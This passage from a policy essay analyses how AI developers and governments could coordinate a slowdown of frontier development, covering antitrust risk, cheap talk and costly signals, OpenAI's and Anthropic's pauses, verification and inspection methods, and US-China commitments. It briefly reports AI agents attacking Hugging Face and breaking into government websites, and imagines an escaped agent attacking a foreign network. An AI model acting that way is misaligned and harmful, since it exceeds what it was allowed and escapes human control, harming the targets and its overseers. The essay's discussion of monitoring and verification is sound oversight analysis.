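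The commitments also asked for less than pacing would. They covered areas such as testing, reporting and watermarks, and none limited how fast a company could develop AI. Wang and colleagues blame vague wording and the lack of any monitoring system, both of which are avoidable, and recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as compliance.

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees that it sometimes has but says that at other times it hasn't.

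### When a pause breaks the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But some kinds are illegal "per se", whatever their justification. Agreements to restrict output are usually among these, and a court could see a joint pause as such an agreement.

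Felstead assesses four forms of pausing that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. In each, a developer pauses after a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities.

| Form | Legal risk | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each developer decides for itself | Low | There is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Moderate | One developer's failed test stops another's work, but the tests are independent |
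| Developers sign an agreement to pause | High | A court may treat it as a restriction of output |
| A law requires the pause | None | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

An assurance contract between developers is the riskiest of the four. The signatures, notices, inspections and penalties that make it credible to rivals would also prove to a court that an agreement exists.

Safety may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. But Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increase output and so favour competition. Felstead also thinks a court might be more lenient because most victims of an AI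 disaster would not be parties to any sale. No court has settled the question for AI, and a company that lost could owe three times the damages.

The legal risk of a commitment also depends on its wording. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it leaves the race unchanged. Even a shared safety standard can be illegal if companies agree not to exceed it. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required.

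Coordination does not always require an agreement. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat competitors as conspirators when they merely anticipate each other's behaviour. Developers in an assurance game might stay within the law if each held back only because it expected the others to.

Companies have to form those expectations somehow, and public statements can later serve as evidence of an illegal agreement. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the subscribers' claim that the companies made an illegal deal, largely through Amodei's essay and the replies to it. The subscribers also cite the July petition. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

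Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Officials were sceptical but open to discussion. In Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, says any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". He pointed to a 2014 statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. That statement would be a good model for exchanging reports of dangerous model behaviour, but a common limit on development speed goes well beyond sharing information.

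Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption and welcomed guidance. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. A law requiring developers to stop at a certain point would remove the antitrust problem altogether. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

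### Does coordination protect the leaders?

Critics of differing politics suspect that the companies want an exemption to protect themselves from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a handful of companies from one country would write the rules for everyone.

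The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* describes how the leading companies would benefit from rules. Large companies can afford audits and compliance staff that a new company may not. Rules could also hold back open models, which may be the most serious long-term competition for Anthropic and OpenAI. The article casts doubt on the evaluators' neutrality, citing links between Anthropic and a funder of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation.

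Altman answered part of the charge by saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before working on safety. Amodei prefers regulation of every US frontier company to a private deal, because regulation would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate.

A stronger reply is that a limit on only the most capable models would shrink the leaders' lead and let smaller companies catch up, so a leader that cared only about its market position would have reason to oppose it. The critics have a better case about fixed costs, such as licences and audits that every developer must pay for whatever the size of its models. Whether a plan protects the leaders therefore depends on its terms. A plan that exempted developers well below the frontier would be hard to explain as an attempt to protect the leaders, unless it also stopped those developers from catching up.

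Some critics also doubt that safety requires coordination. Jonathan Kanter, who used to head the antitrust division, said AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models, because customers will never buy a dangerous product. If so, developers are in a harmony game, and a pledge would add nothing. That is plausible for faults that customers notice and suffer from themselves, but much less so for a disaster that would mostly harm other people, or for risks that arise inside a company before it releases anything, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

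## Signals and verification

A contract binds only the developers that sign it, and a developer will sign or hold back only if it trusts the others enough. In the running example (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0), it must believe its rival is at least 67% likely to hold back. The rival can try to raise that estimate by making a promise, by doing something a racing developer would avoid, or by letting others check what it does.

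### Promises that cost nothing

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't itself change anyone's payoff and nobody can enforce it. Robert Aumann's *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) argues that cheap talk may be worthless even between players who prefer the same equilibrium. Even if developer A has decided to race, it wants B to hold back, because A's payoff is then 3 instead of 2. A will therefore promise restraint whether or not it intends to hold back, so B learns nothing from the promise.

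The objection requires T to be higher than P. In Skyrms's stag hunt, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other hunter does, so he gains nothing by lying about his plans. But a racing developer will nearly always be glad if its rival slows down.

In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin agreed that Aumann's argument has force but still expected talk to help. If A thinks B will believe its promise to hold back, A does best by keeping it, since that gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3. The promise is then self-committing, even though a developer planning to race would make it too. Aumann's argument is strongest when the developer decided what to do before it spoke.

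In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Russell Cooper and colleagues (1992) tested messages in a game with R = 1,000, T = P = 800 and S = 0, which has a belief threshold of 80%. In the later rounds, pairs that could not communicate never reached the better equilibrium. When one player could send a non-binding message, 53% of pairs reached it, and when both could, 91% did. Messages in both directions may have worked better because a player who sends the only message can't be sure the other trusts it.

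These players had no reason to mislead each other, because T and P were equal. Gary Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, used payoffs with T above P. Messages still helped a great deal when the sender sent them before choosing, but much less when the sender chose first, which is the case Aumann had in mind. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 2001) gives Aumann more support, because it found that messages were less effective in a game with his kind of payoffs than in one like Cooper's.

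AI developers are often in the same position as Charness's second group, because they commit money and computing power long before they speak. When Musk gave a three-word endorsement of Amodei's call for pacing, his company xAI had already raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India. He may have been sincere, but a developer set on racing could have written the same thing.

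### Signals that cost something

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a theory of reassurance between states that cannot tell whether the other wants joint cooperation or would exploit it. A trustworthy state can reassure the other with a costly signal, a gesture that an untrustworthy state would hesitate to make.

Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government that planned to attack Western Europe would have needed those tanks. The Soviet halt to nuclear tests in 1985 had been much less convincing, because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and lost little by stopping.

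A signal of restraint is convincing if a developer willing to hold back would send it and an unwilling one would not. Suppose a developer's rival will race unless it receives such a signal. With the payoffs of the running example, a willing developer gains 2 by being believed, because joint restraint is worth 4 to it and joint racing 2. An unwilling developer, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma (T = 5), gains 3, because it can then race alone. If sending the signal lowers both developers' payoffs equally, any reduction large enough to deter the unwilling developer also deters the willing one. The signal therefore has to lower the unwilling developer's payoff by more than 3 and the willing one's by less than 2. Moving researchers from capabilities to safety might meet this condition, since a developer that intends to race has more need of them in capabilities work.

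Real signals rarely separate willing rivals from unwilling ones completely. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is willing to cooperate, and that 90% of willing rivals and 20% of unwilling ones would send a particular signal. Out of 100 such rivals, 36 of the 40 willing ones would send it, and so would 12 of the 60 unwilling ones. If B sends the signal, the chance that it is willing is therefore 36/48, or 75%, above the threshold of 67%. If B does not send it, the chance falls to 4/52, or about 8%.

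How much A learns depends mostly on how many unwilling rivals would do the same:

| Willing rivals that send the signal | Unwilling rivals that send it | Belief that the rival is willing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 90% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 30% | 67% |
| 90% | 20% | 75% |

The first row is Aumann's case, in which everybody makes the promise.

Even if A is 75% sure that B is willing to hold back, that may not be enough, because the threshold applies to what B actually does, and a willing rival will still race if it distrusts A. At 75%, A should hold back only if willing rivals do so at least 89% of the time. So A usually has to send a convincing signal of its own as well.

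### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in the months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI was dealing with both the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

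In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Kommersant's *Axios* (2026), relaying a report by the news site Axios, says the company would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards and in the models' respect for human norms. A spokesperson said this was not the company's first such pause and probably not its last. Two days after news of the pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

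The pauses were expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security rules caused "significant costs and delays" to frontier research. The expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI set no end date for the September pause, so its eventual cost was hard to estimate.

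Outsiders could see that a model had not been released, but not whether a training run had stopped. They also had reason to doubt that OpenAI would tell them promptly. OpenAI and outside researchers had just disclosed several incidents, including break-ins at an Australian government website and at US government portals, and Altman admitted that the company had disclosed them more slowly than it would have liked. Specialists at OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents, many still secret, according to *Axios* (2026).

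Those incidents also weaken the pause as a signal of willingness to cooperate. Even a company that cared only about profit would have good reason to stop training models that kept breaking into government websites, to avoid lawsuits and new laws. If 60% of unwilling developers would have paused in OpenAI's position, as in the second row of the table, a rival's estimate of the chance that OpenAI is willing to cooperate would rise only from 40% to 50%. The pause is better evidence that OpenAI will stop when its own safeguards fail than that it will hold back when only its rivals' safeguards fail.

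### Anthropic's delay

In November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was moving the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The company wanted to meet a higher standard for protecting its model weights and aligning its models before training the next one.

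Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, a limited version of the rule Amodei wants for all developers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also held back general releases of new advanced models.

Amodei described the delays as costly. He noted that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. A six-week delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security work. This reassignment is closer to the kind of signal Kydd describes, because a company that was secretly racing would want those people working on its next model.

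Anthropic also benefits, however. It spends part of the six weeks protecting its algorithmic secrets and fixing security flaws, of which it has already fixed more than 18,000. A purely commercial company would want to do both. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices. Developers unwilling to hold back would want those recruits too, so the more a signal helps with hiring, the weaker it is as evidence of willingness.

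Anthropic's share offering raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers had already dismissed Amodei's September essay as marketing for the offering. The delay is harder to explain as marketing for the offering because Anthropic announced it after the sale. The delay could still support the company's reputation with customers and governments, but investors who had just paid for growth might dislike it.

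Rivals could check little of this. No outsider had seen a schedule with a November start, so none could tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to train then. The new evaluators with employee-like access could confirm that pre-training had not begun and that staff had moved, if they could publish their findings. Anthropic's stock-market listing helps a little, because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about its plans.

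Anthropic's record on promises is mixed. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety measures before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released a model under the third level without the full definition it had promised. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had changed the system and that its policy did contain thresholds for the fourth level. Rivals may reasonably give more weight to six weeks without training than to a policy the company can revise.

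The delay is a stronger signal than OpenAI's pause because no emergency forced it. But it is short, and Amodei paired it with a statement that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable". A rival could conclude that Anthropic will probably slow down by weeks, but would learn little about whether Anthropic would give up its lead. thezvi adds that a company that races to the front to set a good example gives others a reason to race too.

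### What verification has to establish

Signals are evidence of what a developer wants. Verification can work even on a developer that wants to cheat, because it provides evidence of the developer's actions.

It also makes signals more convincing. If the prisoner's dilemma is divided into ten equal steps, as in the earlier example of graduated limits, an unwilling developer that fools its rival for one step before the rival notices gets 0.5 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.3, instead of 2 from racing throughout. Its gain from a quick bluff shrinks from 3 to 0.3, while a willing developer still gains 2 from being believed. A signal that lowers either developer's payoff by 1 now makes the quick bluff worse than racing. The unwilling developer might still hold back for most of the steps and cheat at the end, but its rival benefits from that restraint until then.

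Nuclear inspectors distinguish between correctness, whether what a state has declared is true, and completeness, whether it has declared everything. An agreement on pacing needs both. Inspectors would have to know who owns enough chips for a large training run, what those chips are computing, how capable the unreleased models are, and whether developers are using those models to build their successors. They would also have to detect cheating quickly, because pacing can fail in Fudenberg and Koh's model if cheating stays hidden too long.

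| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images, power use and chip sales | Where the large data centres are | What the chips are computing |
| Features in chips, or devices attached to them | Whether the computing matches what the developer declared | Chips that nobody declared |
| Embedded evaluators | How staff train and use internal models | Projects kept away from the evaluators |
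| Periodic audits | Whether safeguards work when the auditor tests them | Changes between audits |
| Company reports on internal models | What the company is willing to state and defend | Whatever it leaves out |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false reports | Anything that no insider reports |

Large data centres are the easiest part of verification. A training run on 200,000 chips needs roughly 300 megawatts, including cooling, and a site of that size shows up in satellite images and electricity records. But the site could be either training a new model or answering customers' questions.

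In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect undeclared training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the developer would have to show that each snapshot came from a declared training run, for instance by letting inspectors repeat a small part of it. If a secret run used 5% of the developer's chips, a random check of 59 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it used 1%, inspectors would need to check about 300 for the same chance. This works only if inspectors can sample from all the developer's chips, so they also have to track chips from the factory onwards.

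*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance under fairly pessimistic technical and political assumptions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a review, identifies six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features inside chips, two on separate devices attached to the chips, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But Baker and colleagues say only that states could "eventually" verify compliance this way, because many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

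Counting operations also becomes less informative as algorithms improve, so someone has to examine the models themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) grades audits on four levels. The lowest resembles the outside testing that companies already allowed, with limited time and access. The highest is meant to be strong enough to support a treaty between states that do not trust each other. According to Business Standard, the companies that signed the White House Accord will meet regularly to agree on safety standards. Those standards could include a common method for outside audits.

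Embedded evaluators are probably the most useful method now available for verifying a slowdown among US companies. They can read internal messages, watch models in use and ask staff why a project has changed, none of which requires new hardware. They are less useful between countries, because a government could hide a project in a building the evaluators never enter.

### False alarms and secrets

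Inspectors will sometimes accuse a developer that has done nothing wrong. Suppose a quarterly check catches 90% of cheating developers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If one developer in ten is cheating, a third of those flagged will be innocent.

False alarms are dangerous if each side responds to any sign of cheating by racing forever. Over two years, two honest developers go through 16 checks between them, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 56%. Requiring a second, independent check before anyone responds lowers that chance to about 4%. But each round then catches 81% of cheats instead of 90%, and the response comes later.

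OpenAI also has to handle false alarms in its own monitoring. When its system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Stopping first makes sense because a pause does less harm than an escape. Between rivals, a hasty response would mean resuming the race, so it makes more sense to investigate first and begin with a small, reversible response.

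Verification can also expose secrets, because an evaluator who can confirm that a company is not training a new model may also learn how it trains its models. Anthropic is moving its most sensitive work into highly restricted computing clusters, which makes theft harder but could make inspection harder too.

Inspection is more dangerous for states. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an arms agreement needs enough inspection to reveal cheating, but the same inspection may reveal weaknesses the other side can exploit. If any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also expose too much, the states will keep arming even when both would prefer a deal.

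Some proposals try to check declared work without showing inspectors the model weights. A neutral computer repeats part of the work and reports only whether the results match, but both sides have to trust that computer. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for that trust, but they take far too much computing to cover a whole frontier training run.

### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

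Talks between the United States and China in September and November 2026 produced a few written commitments and a larger number of spoken ones.

| Date | Statement | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 September | The two countries will hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents | Written statements from both governments |
| 26 September | The United States will not be "putting on brakes" | Trump, to reporters |
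| 10 November | The two sides expect to exchange practices for testing models before release | Prepared speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| 19 November | The two countries should keep AI under human control | Chinese state news agency's account of Xi's remarks |
| 20 November | Humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI | Bessent, on television |
| 20 November | The leaders agreed on some "joint guardrails" | Trump, at a press conference |

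The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) contains the September commitments. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. Neither the dialogue nor the communication channel for AI incidents limits what either country may build. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the channel had no start date and the two sides had not specified which incidents it covers or what information they would share.

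Trump's spoken remarks that day suggested that he did not favor restraint. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States led by at least a year and as saying, "I'm not looking to open it up." A country that will not open up its AI work cannot easily prove that it is holding back, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

Bessent's speech before the November summit went further than the fact sheet. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for evaluating advanced models, though he was describing what he hoped the talks would produce. Common tests would help with verification because each government would know what the other's results meant.

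No written statement released after the November talks included the agreement on military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent described the agreement in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A missile-defence system that fires by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. In China's published account, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays it, Xi calls for AI to remain "under human control" but does not mention military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

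The narrower 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was firmer in this respect. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House put it in a statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it. Writing a promise down gives both sides the same words to cite when they disagree about a breach, though it does not enforce the promise.

Trump also said after the summit that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous*. But that week the US took a more substantial step in the other direction. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve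 humans, Bessent says*. The restrictions may be sensible if the United States expects China to race, but to Beijing they look like evidence that Washington wants to win. China's *Global Times* had already described Amodei's proposal for pacing as an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese network, Washington could warn Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. Aumann's objection applies here too, because a government that had ordered it would also call it an accident. The warning would be more believable if it came with logs that Chinese experts could examine. The channel's value therefore depends heavily on what information the two governments will share, which they have not settled.
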